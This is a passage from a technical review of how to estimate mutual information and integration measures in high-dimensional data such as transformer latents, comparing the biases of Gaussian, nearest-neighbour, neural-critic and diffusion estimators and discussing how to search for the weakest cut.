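The same result holds for Gaussian variables that do depend on each other. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, show that the bias of ln det Σ̂ depends only on the number of samples and the number of dimensions p. For small p/N it is about −p(p + 1)/(2N). A Gaussian entropy contains half the log determinant, so its bias is half as large. Adding the biases for X and Y and subtracting that for the pair gives

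[(d₁ + d₂)(d₁ + d₂ + 1) − d₁(d₁ + 1) − d₂(d₂ + 1)]/(4N) = d₁d₂/(2N).

If the data aren't Gaussian, the Gaussian formula has a separate error that more samples don't remove. In the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, the formula worked well even for mildly distorted Gaussian data, but it failed for heavy-tailed Student distributions, where the variables can be uncorrelated but still tend to take extreme values together. It also misses the dependence between the two coordinates in the earlier superposition example.

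### Spurious integration

The same subtraction applies to the biases in whole-minus-sum information. If a system has a + b coordinates and a cut divides them into parts of sizes a and b, the average spurious integration is

[(a + b)² − a² − b²]/(2N) = ab/N.

For a latent with 768 dimensions, this gives:

| Size of the smaller part | Spurious integration, 10,000 samples | Spurious integration, 1,000,000 samples |
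|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| 384 | 14.7 | 0.15 |

With 10,000 independent samples, two halves that don't interact appear to have about 15 nats (21 bits) of integration. These values include only the leading term, and the fuller formula of Cai and colleagues gives about 16.6 nats for the even split.

The bias also affects which cut looks weakest. Suppose the true loss is zero for an even cut and 10 nats for a lopsided cut that removes one coordinate. The estimates are about 14.7 and 10.1 nats, so a search would choose the lopsided cut by mistake. Without a correction, the bias pushes searches towards lopsided cuts, where it is smallest. Dividing the loss by the size of the smaller part reverses this preference, because the bias per coordinate is 0.08 nats for the lopsided cut and 0.04 for the even one.

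A simple check is to repeat the measurement on half the data. If the integration roughly doubles, most of it is bias.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid both bins and the Gaussian assumption by looking at distances between samples. Their main estimator works as follows:

1. For each sample (xᵢ, yᵢ), find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y.
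2. Count the samples closer than this in X alone, n_x(i), and in Y alone, n_y(i).
3. Average over all samples:

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the estimate is roughly ln[kN/(n_x n_y)]. With N = 10,000 and k = 4, the estimate is near ln 1 = 0 if about 200 samples lie within the distance in X and about 200 in Y. In that case, 4 in 10,000 samples are close in both, as expected if the variables are independent. If both counts are instead about 20, the 4 samples close in both are about 100 times as many as expected under independence, and the estimate is about ln 100 = 4.6.

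Using the same distance in the joint space and in X and Y makes the volume terms cancel and reduces the error. Kraskov and colleagues suggest k between 2 and 4 for most purposes. They add tiny random noise to separate samples that coincide because the data have too few digits. In their tests, the estimator was correct on average whenever X and Y were independent, in any number of dimensions. They conjecture that this is always true but have no proof.

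When X and Y do depend on each other, the estimate tends to be too low in high dimensions. Even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the distance in step 1 is large and the estimate averages over detail in the density. Marx and Fischer (2021), in *Estimating Mutual Information via Geodesic kNN*, observe that the counts n_x and n_y then grow, sometimes enough to make the estimate negative. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) notes that in the original paper's examples, every estimate that differed meaningfully from the true value was too low.

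*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that the bias shrinks as N^(−1/K), apart from logarithmic factors, where K is again the total number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the bias with ten dimensions in total takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

Czyż and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour estimator on Gaussian variables X and Y, whose mutual information was about 1.02 nats. Two pairs of coordinates had a correlation of 0.8, and all the others were noise. With 10,000 samples, the estimator recovered about 70% of the true value when X and Y had five dimensions each, and 10% when they had 25 each. The Gaussian formula has an upward bias of only about 0.03 nats with 25 dimensions each. The nearest-neighbour estimator was accurate when all the coordinates were correlated with one another, so its error depends on how the dependence is spread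 across the coordinates as well as on the number of dimensions.

This downward bias can make whole-minus-sum information negative because the whole has more dimensions than its parts. Suppose two halves don't interact and each carries 1 nat into the next step. If the estimator recovers 90% of the information in each half but only 70% of the 2 nats in the whole, the estimate is 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4 nats, although the true value is 0. An even cut may also look weaker than a lopsided one, since the estimator underestimates a part with nearly all the coordinates almost as much as the whole. The Gaussian formula and the nearest-neighbour method can therefore lead a search to opposite kinds of cut on the same data.

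### Conditional terms

Conditional terms such as colonial individuality, I(S′;S|E), are biased too. For the Gaussian formula, the leading bias of I(A;B|C) is the number of coordinates in A times the number in B, divided by 2N. If the system has s coordinates and the environment has e, this bias is s²/(2N) for organismal and colonial individuality and s·e/(2N) for driven individuality, I(S′;E|S).

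With ten coordinates in the system, 758 in the environment and 10,000 samples, the biases are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.38 nats. The driven term has the largest bias, so an informationally closed system would appear to receive information from its environment. The same problem affects the dependence D(W) used in searches for independent subspaces.

Conditioning on the environment's e coordinates also uses up e of the N samples, so the bias of the colonial term is closer to s²/(2(N − e)). With only 1,000 samples, this raises the bias from 0.05 to about 0.21 nats.

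Nearest-neighbour estimates of conditional terms fail in the other direction. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, use distances in all the variables together, written here for the colonial term. If k is the number of neighbours and n(·) counts the samples within the same distance in the named variables, each continuous sample contributes

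ψ(k) − ψ(n(S′,E)) − ψ(n(S,E)) + ψ(n(E)).

When E has many coordinates, one of them usually determines the distance to the k-th neighbour. Most samples close in E are then also close in all the other variables, so the four terms cancel. Mesner and Shalizi prove that, for a fixed number of samples, the estimate tends to zero as E gains dimensions that keep adding entropy. In a large network, the estimate could therefore be near zero even for a part with a perfect memory of its own.

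The chain rule splits I(S′;S,E) in two ways, as I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) or as I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E), and the two sums must be equal. They can differ when each term is estimated separately with a nearest-neighbour method. The Gaussian formula always gives equal sums if every term uses the same sample covariance matrix, but the individual terms can still be wrong.

### Subtracting the bias

The Gaussian bias depends only on the numbers of dimensions and samples, so one can calculate and subtract it. This works well for Gaussian data with many more samples than dimensions. Cai and colleagues show that random error remains, and that no estimator of the entropy is consistent unless the ratio of dimensions to samples goes to zero. When there are more dimensions than samples, consistent estimation is impossible even if the coordinates are known to be independent with the same unknown variance.

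The correction is also less reliable for activations with rare, extreme values. If two uncorrelated coordinates tend to be extreme on the same tokens, the mean square of their sample correlation exceeds 1/N, so the formula removes too little bias.

*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) extends the bias subtraction to redundancy and synergy. It uses a heuristic that corrects the union information by the same percentage as the total. In tests with ten dimensions per variable, this correction brought the estimates close to the true values even for small samples. The printed bias formula gives the bias of the log determinant, so it needs to be halved to give the bias of the entropy.

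Another way to find the bias is to shuffle the data. Randomly re-pairing the present and next states makes the true mutual information zero, so the average estimate over shuffles is the bias under independence. Witter and Houghton (2021), in *A note on the unbiased estimation of mutual information*, calculate this average exactly, without shuffling, for a nearest-neighbour estimator of the mutual information between discrete labels and points in a space.

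How well shuffling works depends on the estimator. With the Gaussian formula, it reproduces ab/N if the same permutation applies to every coordinate. With overfilled bins, both the real and the shuffled data give ln N, so the difference is zero even for strongly dependent variables. With the estimator of Kraskov and colleagues, shuffled data give about zero, so subtracting that value leaves the downward bias in place. For conditional terms, a plain shuffle also destroys the link with the environment. Shuffling only among samples with similar environments would preserve it, but such samples hardly exist in high dimensions.

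### Shrinkage and projection

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of it and a simpler matrix, usually one without correlations. This reduces chance correlations and works even with fewer samples than dimensions, but it also weakens real correlations. Shrinking towards the identity matrix gives the same result if the activations are rotated, but the result depends on their scale. Shrinking towards a diagonal matrix of the sample variances makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

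Marrelec, Messé and Bellec (2016), in *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering*, derive a form of shrinkage from a test of whether two groups of variables are dependent. For large N, their score is approximately

N Î − (d₁d₂/2) ln N.

The penalty divided by N is ln N times the Gaussian bias, or about nine times the bias at 10,000 samples. The penalised score helps to decide whether two groups are related but isn't an unbiased estimate of how much information they share. On simulated data, the score identified groups better than raw or normalised mutual information. On brain scans, normalised mutual information systematically favoured very large groups, so dividing by a measure of size doesn't necessarily remove the effect of size.

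Projection reduces the number of dimensions before estimation. In recordings from the mouse visual cortex, Venkatesh and colleagues kept the ten principal components with the most variance in each brain region. With ten dimensions on each side and 10,000 samples, the Gaussian bias is 0.005 nats. But projecting X and Y can lower their mutual information and never raise it, and Guda's results on the predicted token suggest that directions with little variance can still matter. Whole-minus-sum information can rise or fall under projection because both of its terms change.

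Marx and Fischer instead assume that all the shared information lies on a curved, low-dimensional surface. They use decision trees to estimate distances along this surface, then apply the nearest-neighbour method to those distances. If the assumption holds, the convergence rate depends on the surface's dimension. Learned estimators, covered in the next section, rely on similar structure.

### Sliced mutual information

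Slicing avoids having to choose a projection. It draws a random direction θ for X and another, φ, for Y, estimates the mutual information between θᵀX and φᵀY, and averages the estimates over many such pairs of directions. Each estimate involves only two scalar variables, so the method needs few samples. If the estimates were exact, their average would be zero only if X and Y were independent.

*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) argues that sliced mutual information is nevertheless a misleading measure of dependence. In its main example, each of d independent coordinates of X has a correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of Y. The mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), which grows with d. The sliced value falls towards zero at a rate of 1/d, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the projections of X and Y onto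 them are almost independent. For 768 dimensions, the sliced value never exceeds about 0.00065 nats, even as ρ approaches 1 and the mutual information becomes infinite.

Sliced mutual information also increases when coordinates repeat each other. If one coordinate of X is copied into all the others, and likewise for Y, the mutual information falls to that of a single pair, while the sliced value rises to that same level. Semenenko and colleagues found the same early plateau and 1/d decline in tests on several non-Gaussian distributions.

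This makes sliced mutual information a poor substitute for mutual information when calculating whole-minus-sum information. Suppose every coordinate depends only on its own past, with correlation ρ, so that no cut loses any information. The sliced value is about ρ²/(2d) for the whole and ρ²/d for each half. Subtracting both halves from the whole gives −3ρ²/(2d) instead of the correct value of zero, and this error would remain even with unlimited data.

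A variant called max-slicing uses the most informative directions instead of averaging over directions. Semenenko and colleagues note that, for Gaussian variables, it counts only the k strongest of the d independent correlations, so its value can fall when dependence becomes stronger but more evenly spread.

### Tokens and time steps as samples

All the sample sizes above assume independent samples. Successive tokens usually come from the same passage, and successive states of a world model from the same episode, so each new one partly repeats the last. A chance resemblance between two unrelated coordinates then lasts for several samples instead of cancelling quickly. If each coordinate has a correlation of ρ with its own value one step earlier, ρ² with the value two steps earlier and so on, the mean square of a chance correlation rises from 1/N to about κ/N, where

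κ = (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

If the layers of a transformer are the time steps and tokens are the samples, N tokens count as about N/κ independent samples, as long as what each layer adds persists across tokens in the same way. With ρ = 0.5, 10,000 tokens count as 6,000 independent samples, and the spurious integration of the even split rises from about 15 to 25 nats. With ρ = 0.9, they count as only about 1,050, fewer than the 1,536 dimensions of two successive latents, so the leading-order formula no longer applies.

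If tokens or time steps are themselves the clock, the effect on integration can be reversed. Suppose that each coordinate's next value is ρ times its present one plus fresh noise, and no coordinate influences another. The leading bias is then

(ab/N)(3 − κ)/2.

Chance correlations that involve the fresh noise don't last, so their mean square stays at 1/N. Chance correlations between the two parts at the same moment do last, and they look like information that both parts hold. Whole-minus-sum information subtracts this shared information twice. At ρ = 0.5, the spurious integration falls by a third, and above about ρ = 0.71 it becomes negative.

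Shuffling single tokens would not reveal this error, because shuffling destroys the persistence that causes it. A better control for a given cut pairs the history of one part from one text with the history of the other part from a different text. Each part keeps its own dynamics, and any integration that remains is bias.

Nearest-neighbour estimators need a further precaution, since a sample's closest neighbours may just be the states at adjacent tokens. One can exclude neighbours that are close in time, but the simplest solution for a language model is to use only one pair of successive states from each text. 10,000 independent samples then require 10,000 unrelated texts.

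## Neural-network estimators of mutual information

Binning and nearest-neighbour estimators need far too many samples in high dimensions, and the Gaussian formula captures only linear dependence. Neural estimators train a network to find what X and Y have in common. This works well if a few hidden variables account for the dependence. But the error in a neural estimate can easily exceed the integration that a researcher wants to measure.

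### Telling true pairs from shuffled pairs

Take a set of recorded pairs (x, y), such as a latent at two successive steps, and make a second set by giving each x a randomly chosen y. Then train a classifier on an equal mix of the two sets. For an ideal classifier, the odds that a pair is a true one are

r(x,y) = p(x,y) / [p(x) p(y)],

and the mutual information is the average of log r over the true pairs. Suppose X and Y are fair bits that always agree. The pair (0, 0) makes up half of the true pairs and a quarter of the shuffled ones, so the odds are 2 to 1. The same holds for (1, 1), and log₂ 2 gives the correct value of 1 bit.

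A trained network only approximates these odds, so most methods rely on a bound that holds for imperfect networks too. Let T(x,y) be the score that a network, called the critic, gives to a pair. Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan's bound is

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T],

where E is an average over all possible pairs of the named kind. To derive it, multiply the density of shuffled pairs by e^T and divide by E_shuffled[e^T], so that the result g(x,y) is again a probability density. Then

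I(X;Y) − (E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]) = E_true[ln p(x,y)/g(x,y)].

The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. It is zero when T equals ln r plus any constant, so a better critic brings the bound closer to the true value.

MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains the critic to maximise this bound, using sample averages in place of the exact ones. The second term is hard to estimate because a few shuffled pairs with high scores dominate the average of e^T. Suppose X takes n equally likely values and Y equals X. Then r is n for matching pairs and 0 for all others, and only one shuffled pair in n matches. If a sample of shuffled pairs contains no match, the ideal critic's average of e^T is 0 and the estimate is infinite. MINE is therefore no longer a strict lower bound when it uses sample averages.

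SMILE reduces the variance of the estimates by clipping T to a range from −τ to τ in the second term. With τ = 5, each shuffled pair counts for at most e⁵ ≈ 148. But raising a score above 5 still increases the first term without increasing the second, so SMILE can overestimate the mutual information when the true value is high.

InfoNCE applies the Donsker–Varadhan bound to each x separately. From a batch of K true pairs, the critic has to pick out the y that belongs to each x:

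Î = (1/K) Σᵢ ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ].

The true partner yᵢ is one of the K candidates in the inner sum, so that sum is at least e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ). The ratio in square brackets therefore cannot exceed K, and the estimate cannot exceed ln K nats. For a batch of 128 pairs, the ceiling is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, however good the critic is. Measuring 20 bits would require a batch of about a million pairs.

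### A limit on every guaranteed bound

Other lower bounds have a similar limit. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) cites David McAllester and Karl Stratos's theorem that if a lower bound holds with high confidence for every possible distribution, its value from N samples can't exceed the order of log N.

An example from Foresti and colleagues helps explain why. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal bins X falls into, so the mutual information is log₂ n bits. Suppose 10,000 samples all fall into different bins. This would be almost certain with a trillion bins, but would also happen more than a third of the time with 50 million. A lower bound that is reliable in both cases can't be much above log₂ 50,000,000 ≈ 26 bits, even if the true number of bins is a trillion.

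The theorem limits only what can be guaranteed, so a method that assumes a particular kind of distribution can return much larger estimates, and they may be correct. But Foresti and colleagues found that estimates of high mutual information levelled off even on Gaussian data, which they attribute partly to numerical precision. If the correlation between two Gaussian variables differs from 1 by 10⁻⁶, roughly the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers, their mutual information is 6.6 nats (9.5 bits). When the correlation is this close to 1, tiny errors in it cause large errors in the mutual information.

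### A test with 500 dimensions

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested neural estimators on data with many dimensions but a simple hidden structure. They drew ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables that shared 4 bits in total. One fixed random network expanded the ten x values into 500 coordinates, and another did the same for the ten y values. With unlimited data, InfoNCE and SMILE recovered the true information from the 500 coordinates, although InfoNCE's estimates could not exceed 7 bits. A linear method based on correlations failed, and its estimate kept growing as it included more correlations.

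With limited data, the estimators differed greatly. The table gives their estimates in bits, and the true value is 4. "Protocol" means a set of checks and corrections the paper proposes.

| Estimator | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with the protocol | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| f-DIME, best of three versions | 1.14 | 3.51 |
| LMI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov and colleagues) | 1 to 2.8 | 1 to 2.8 |
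| MINDE, two versions | failed | 131 and 412 |

f-DIME trains a critic but then calculates the information directly from the learned odds, which avoids MINE's unstable average. LMI first compresses X and Y and then applies a nearest-neighbour estimator. MINDE uses diffusion models, which the section on denoising below explains. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran f-DIME with its original settings, and the data had exactly the low-dimensional structure that their own protocol assumes, so the comparison favours the protocol somewhat. Still, an error of 127 bits or more is hard to blame on that.

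When the true mutual information was 8 bits, SMILE overestimated it badly as the number of samples grew. A version that adds noise to the critic's internal representations, and penalises those far from a standard Gaussian, was accurate from a few hundred samples upward.

### Why the hidden dimension matters

To separate the effect of hidden dimensions from that of observed ones, Abdelaleem and colleagues kept the total mutual information at 4 bits and the observed dimensions at 500, but spread the information over more hidden pairs. With ten pairs, each pair's correlation was about 0.65, and the estimate came close to 4 bits with far fewer than 500 samples. With 100 pairs, the correlation fell to 0.23, and the estimate captured only part of the information even with 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, the correlation fell to 0.11, and the estimates stayed far below 4 bits.

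For linear Gaussian data, they derive the number of samples needed to detect any dependence at all. If d is the number of hidden pairs and ρ the correlation in each, then

N > d(1 − ρ)² / (2ρ²).

For 4 bits in total, this gives about 1 sample for ten pairs, 550 for 100 and 18,000 for 500. When the correlations are weak, the requirement grows with the square of d, because adding hidden dimensions produces more chance correlations and weakens the signal in each dimension. The number of observed coordinates matters less because the critic can learn to ignore combinations that carry no shared information. The formula leaves out the extra samples needed to learn a nonlinear critic, but in the experiments the estimates first became nonzero at sample sizes just above this threshold.

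### The reliability protocol

A neural estimator always returns a number, even when it has far too little data. The protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues is meant to reveal such cases:

1. Use a critic of the form T(x,y) = g(x)·h(y), where the networks g and h each output k numbers. Begin with InfoNCE and k = 1.
2. After each pass through the training data, calculate the estimate on held-out pairs. Find the pass where this is highest, and record the estimate on the *training* pairs from that same pass.
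3. Split the data into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10, and repeat the estimation on each part.
4. Increase k until the estimates stop rising.
5. Plot the estimates against γ. Each part has N/γ samples, so a bias proportional to 1/N appears as a straight line. Extend the line to γ = 0, which represents unlimited data.
6. If the points curve, leave out the largest values of γ. If only five or fewer values remain, report that the estimation failed. Otherwise, report the extrapolated value with the prediction interval of the fit.

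Step 2 is unusual because researchers normally report results on held-out data. But the held-out estimate tends to be too low, because the critic was fitted to other pairs. The training estimate keeps rising past the true value as the critic memorises the training pairs. Stopping when the held-out estimate peaks is a compromise between these two errors. The theoretical argument for stopping there assumes a nearly ideal critic, so the main evidence for the method is that it worked in the tests.

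The intervals account only for random scatter, not for errors that persist at every sample size. In the table, 3.7 ± 0.1 is three error bars below the true value. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the protocol to f-DIME with 16,384 samples, the points lay on a straight line and gave an estimate with a narrow interval, 3.51 ± 0.06. With 256 samples, f-DIME passed the numerical test for curvature despite an estimate of 1.14 bits, and only the poor fit at large γ revealed the problem. In one task from the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, a critic with 16 units per layer returned 0.69 ± 0.04 nats and also passed the curvature test. The true value was 1.02, and a critic with 256 units per layer returned 0.99. So a researcher should also vary the critic's size before trusting a straight line.

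### Estimating information by removing noise

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to remove noise from data. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, use this ability to estimate mutual information. If Y is informative about X, then knowing y makes it easier to reconstruct a noisy x. Let e(s) be the mean squared error of the best possible reconstruction at signal-to-noise ratio s, and e(s|y) the error when y is also known. Then, in nats,

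I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [e(s) − e(s|y)] ds,

with the integral from zero to infinity. For two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the errors are 1/(1 + s) and v/(1 + vs), where v = 1 − ρ². The integral gives −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is the usual formula.

In practice, one network learns both tasks by receiving y in half of the training examples and a blank in the other half. The batch size does not cap the estimate, but the estimate can be too high or too low because a real network's errors are larger than the ideal ones and enter the formula with opposite signs.

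Subtracting two large errors to find a small gap also makes the estimate noisy and sometimes negative. For ideal networks, the gap equals the average squared distance between the two reconstructions, which can't be negative. Yu and colleagues found that calculating the gap this way gives a much smoother estimate. With this change and a better choice of noise levels, their method succeeded on 39 of the 40 tasks in the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, compared with 35 for MINDE, when all methods had 100,000 training samples. But the smoother version underestimated high values, and plain subtraction was more accurate between 10 and 15 nats.

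Foresti and colleagues show that diffusion estimators can exceed the batch ceiling but are sensitive to how the data are distributed. With 64 dimensions each for X and Y, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, the diffusion estimator MINDE recovered about 100 nats for correlated Gaussian variables, and only 50 after the same variables were stretched to make each coordinate uniform. This stretching doesn't change the mutual information, but a diffusion model must learn the shape of the data as well as the dependence, and the sharp edges of a uniform distribution are hard to learn. With few samples, the diffusion estimators tended to overestimate mutual information.

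### A network trained on known answers

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains one network that takes a whole dataset as input and estimates its mutual information, instead of fitting a new network to each dataset. The training data were 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples and X and Y of 2 to 32 dimensions. The trained network produces an estimate in under a millisecond. Its mean squared error was about ten times lower than the nearest-neighbour estimator's on families of distributions used in training and about five times lower on new ones.

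However, the new families came from the same generator as the familiar ones, whereas activations do not. A version of the network also predicts an upper bound, which the true value exceeded in 4.3% of cases for familiar families and 27.5% for new ones. Gritsai and colleagues provide a check of how far a dataset lies from the training examples. They also recommend projecting larger inputs to fewer than 32 dimensions, which could discard most of the information in a latent with 768 coordinates.

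### Benchmarks on images and text

The true mutual information between two real images is unknown, but researchers can construct pairs for which it is known. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, paired different images of the same handwritten digit, so that X and Y shared only the digit's identity. With two equally likely digits, X and Y share 1 bit. Combining ten such pairs into one gives 10 bits. For text, Lee and Rhee used sentence embeddings of film reviews from the language model BERT, fine-tuned to separate the two classes of review.

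The table shows mean squared errors at a true value of 10 bits. NWJ is a looser bound that replaces ln E[e^T] with E[e^T]/e.

| Data | InfoNCE | MINE | SMILE, τ = 1 | NWJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 18.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Images | 16.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Sentence embeddings | 17.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

InfoNCE was off by about 4 bits on every dataset, and the most accurate of the other three methods varied by dataset. But when the true mutual information was 2 bits, all the estimators had errors below 0.3 bits. Resizing the images from 100 to 10,000 pixels made no difference, which supports the finding that the number of observed dimensions matters little. However, when Lee and Rhee placed the digits on unrelated background photographs, accuracy at 2 bits dropped sharply once the backgrounds reached about 40% of full strength.

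In one test, they passed both images through the image network ResNet-50 and estimated the mutual information between the activations at each layer. Processing can't add information, so the true value can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. The estimates rose instead, with jumps where the size of the activations changed. The lower layers contained the information, but the estimators failed to detect it. If estimated mutual information increases with depth in a language model, the cause could be the same.

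In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion estimators and found that none was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour estimators were best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critic-based estimators worked with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low but failed when it was high. Diffusion estimators were best when the mutual information was high but needed the most data.

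The estimators were much more accurate when the data was compressed first. On raw handwritten digits that shared 2.3 nats, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and the better version of MINDE by 0.51. On photographs that a trained image network had reduced to 16 numbers, the nearest-neighbour estimator, MINE and InfoNCE were all within 0.03 nats. With 512 numbers, the nearest-neighbour estimator took too long and both versions of MINDE became unstable, but the critics stayed within 0.05 nats. Abdelaleem and colleagues also obtained stable estimates from far fewer photographs when they built the critic on a pretrained image network. These results are encouraging for measuring the activations of a trained model, which are already processed in this way. But the tests measured information about a class label, and networks trained to recognise classes make that information easy to find.

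### Is the dependence in latents low-dimensional?

The mutual information between successive layers of a transformer is usually above InfoNCE's ceiling, because every coordinate of the residual stream helps to predict its own next value. In the earlier example with 768 independent dimensions and a variance ratio of 100, the total was about 2,600 bits. Very few samples are needed to detect such a strong dependence, but InfoNCE would need a batch of 2²⁶⁰⁰ pairs to measure it in full. Adding more noise could bring the total below the ceiling, but it would also erase the fine differences that the network may be using.

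The dependence between two small parts of a latent, or between a latent and a single property of the text, may be much simpler. The protocol can test this, because the value of k at which its estimates stop rising indicates how many hidden dimensions the dependence has. If the estimates are still rising at the largest k the data can support, the estimate at that k is probably too low.

Sparse features pose a different problem. Suppose a feature is on for 0.4% of tokens and keeps its state at the next step. Its present state gives 0.038 bits about its next one, and about 85% of this comes from the rare tokens where it is on. Fewer than half of 128-token batches contain such a token. Foresti and colleagues built an artificial test with one dominant value and rare informative ones, and found that estimators tend to miss the information from the rare values.

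### Subtracting separate estimates

Whole-minus-sum information requires one estimate for the whole and one for each part, and the errors in these estimates need not cancel. Suppose two halves of a system don't interact and each carries 5 bits into the next step. The whole carries 10 bits, so the true difference is zero. With a batch of 128, the InfoNCE estimate for the whole cannot exceed 7 bits. If the estimates for the halves are correct, the result is at most 7 − 5 − 5 = −3 bits. Subtracting two lower bounds from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference, so even the sign of the result can be wrong.

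Random errors add up too. If three separately trained networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the error of the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.35 bits. Gritsai and colleagues saw signs of this when they combined their network's separate predictions of the entropies of X, Y and the pair. The error was about five times as large as when the network predicted mutual information directly, although results varied widely between runs.

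One test from the literature on estimators checks whether the estimated mutual information of two independent copies of a pair is twice that of one copy. Equivalently, a system of two non-interacting parts should have zero whole-minus-sum information. Yu and colleagues report that MMG passed this test on handwritten digits, while the pretrained network of Gritsai and colleagues did not pass it reliably on their data. The control for persistent samples, which pairs the histories of two parts from unrelated texts, is a version of this test that works on any latent.

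Using one network for every term should help, because the estimates will then share some of their errors. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues do this for the nine mutual informations in integrated information decomposition. It also makes sense to apply the protocol's subsampling steps to the difference itself, since three estimates can each look stable while their small remaining trends add up.

Some quantities can be estimated without subtracting separately trained estimates. Yu and colleagues' formula expresses a conditional term such as driven individuality, I(S′;E|S), as half the area between two reconstruction-error curves for S′, one with S known and one with both S and E known. A single network can learn both, and the formula's squared-distance form keeps the result from becoming negative. Whole-minus-sum information has no equivalent form because its true value can be negative.

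### Total correlation and O-information

Two further quantities describe the dependence among many units at one moment. Total correlation is the correction that separates stochastic interaction from whole-minus-sum information. For n units, it is

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

The total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits for three identical fair bits, and 3 − 2 = 1 bit for three bits that always contain an even number of ones.

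O-information indicates whether this dependence is mostly redundant or mostly synergistic. It subtracts the dual total correlation, which is the joint entropy minus what remains uncertain about each unit once all the others are known:

Ω = TC − [H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all others)].

The value is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. The three identical bits score 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and the three even-parity bits score 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

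The methods for mutual information carry over to total correlation with small changes. A critic can learn to tell true activation vectors from vectors in which every unit's value comes from a different sample, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound then applies as before. A diffusion model can compare the error of reconstructing each unit by itself with the error of reconstructing them all together. One can also add up ordinary mutual informations:

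TC = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃) + … + I(X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ).

InfoNCE can estimate each of these terms at up to log K, so the sum can reach (n − 1) log K. But the errors also add up, and the last terms involve nearly all the dimensions.

O-information is much harder to estimate. In terms of total correlations, it is

Ω = Σᵢ TC(all units except i) − (n − 2) TC(all units).

For 768 coordinates, this takes 769 estimates, and the last one is multiplied by 766. If that estimate alone is wrong by 0.1 bits, the O-information is wrong by about 77 bits. If all 769 estimates are too low by 0.1 bits, the errors nearly cancel and the result is off by 0.2 bits, but separately trained networks are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. O-information is therefore realistic for a handful of attention heads or groups of features, but not for all the coordinates of a latent.

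## Finding the weakest cut with limited data

To measure the integration of a latent, a researcher estimates how much information each cut would lose and reports the loss at the weakest one. A latent with hundreds of coordinates has far too many possible cuts to try them all, so the researcher has to use a shortcut. Even a complete search can give a badly wrong value, because small errors in the estimates can change which cut looks weakest.

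### Why the weakest cut needs a correction for size

Suppose units A and B interact strongly, and so do C and D, but the two pairs don't interact with each other. Cutting A and C from B and D breaks both interactions and loses a lot of information, but cutting between the pairs loses none, so the four units are two separate systems. *Information integration in large brain networks* (Toker and Sommer, 2019) compares a network's integration to the strength of a chain, which depends on its weakest link.

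The smallest loss often comes from cutting off a single unit, simply because one unit has little information to share. Many definitions therefore adjust for size when selecting the cut. In the general form that Mediano and colleagues give, the weakest cut is the one that minimises

f / K, with K = (r − 1) min H(M_k),

where f is the loss, r is the number of parts, and the minimum is over the parts. The researcher then reports f at the selected cut, not f/K. Whole-minus-sum information and stochastic interaction originally came with this rule. Integrated synergy selects by f alone, and the decoder-based and geometric measures make every unit its own part.

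For continuous activations, K is a differential entropy, which can be negative, as it is for a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation below about 0.24. If two cuts have the same negative K, the rule selects the one with the larger loss. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, therefore consider this correction inappropriate for continuous variables.

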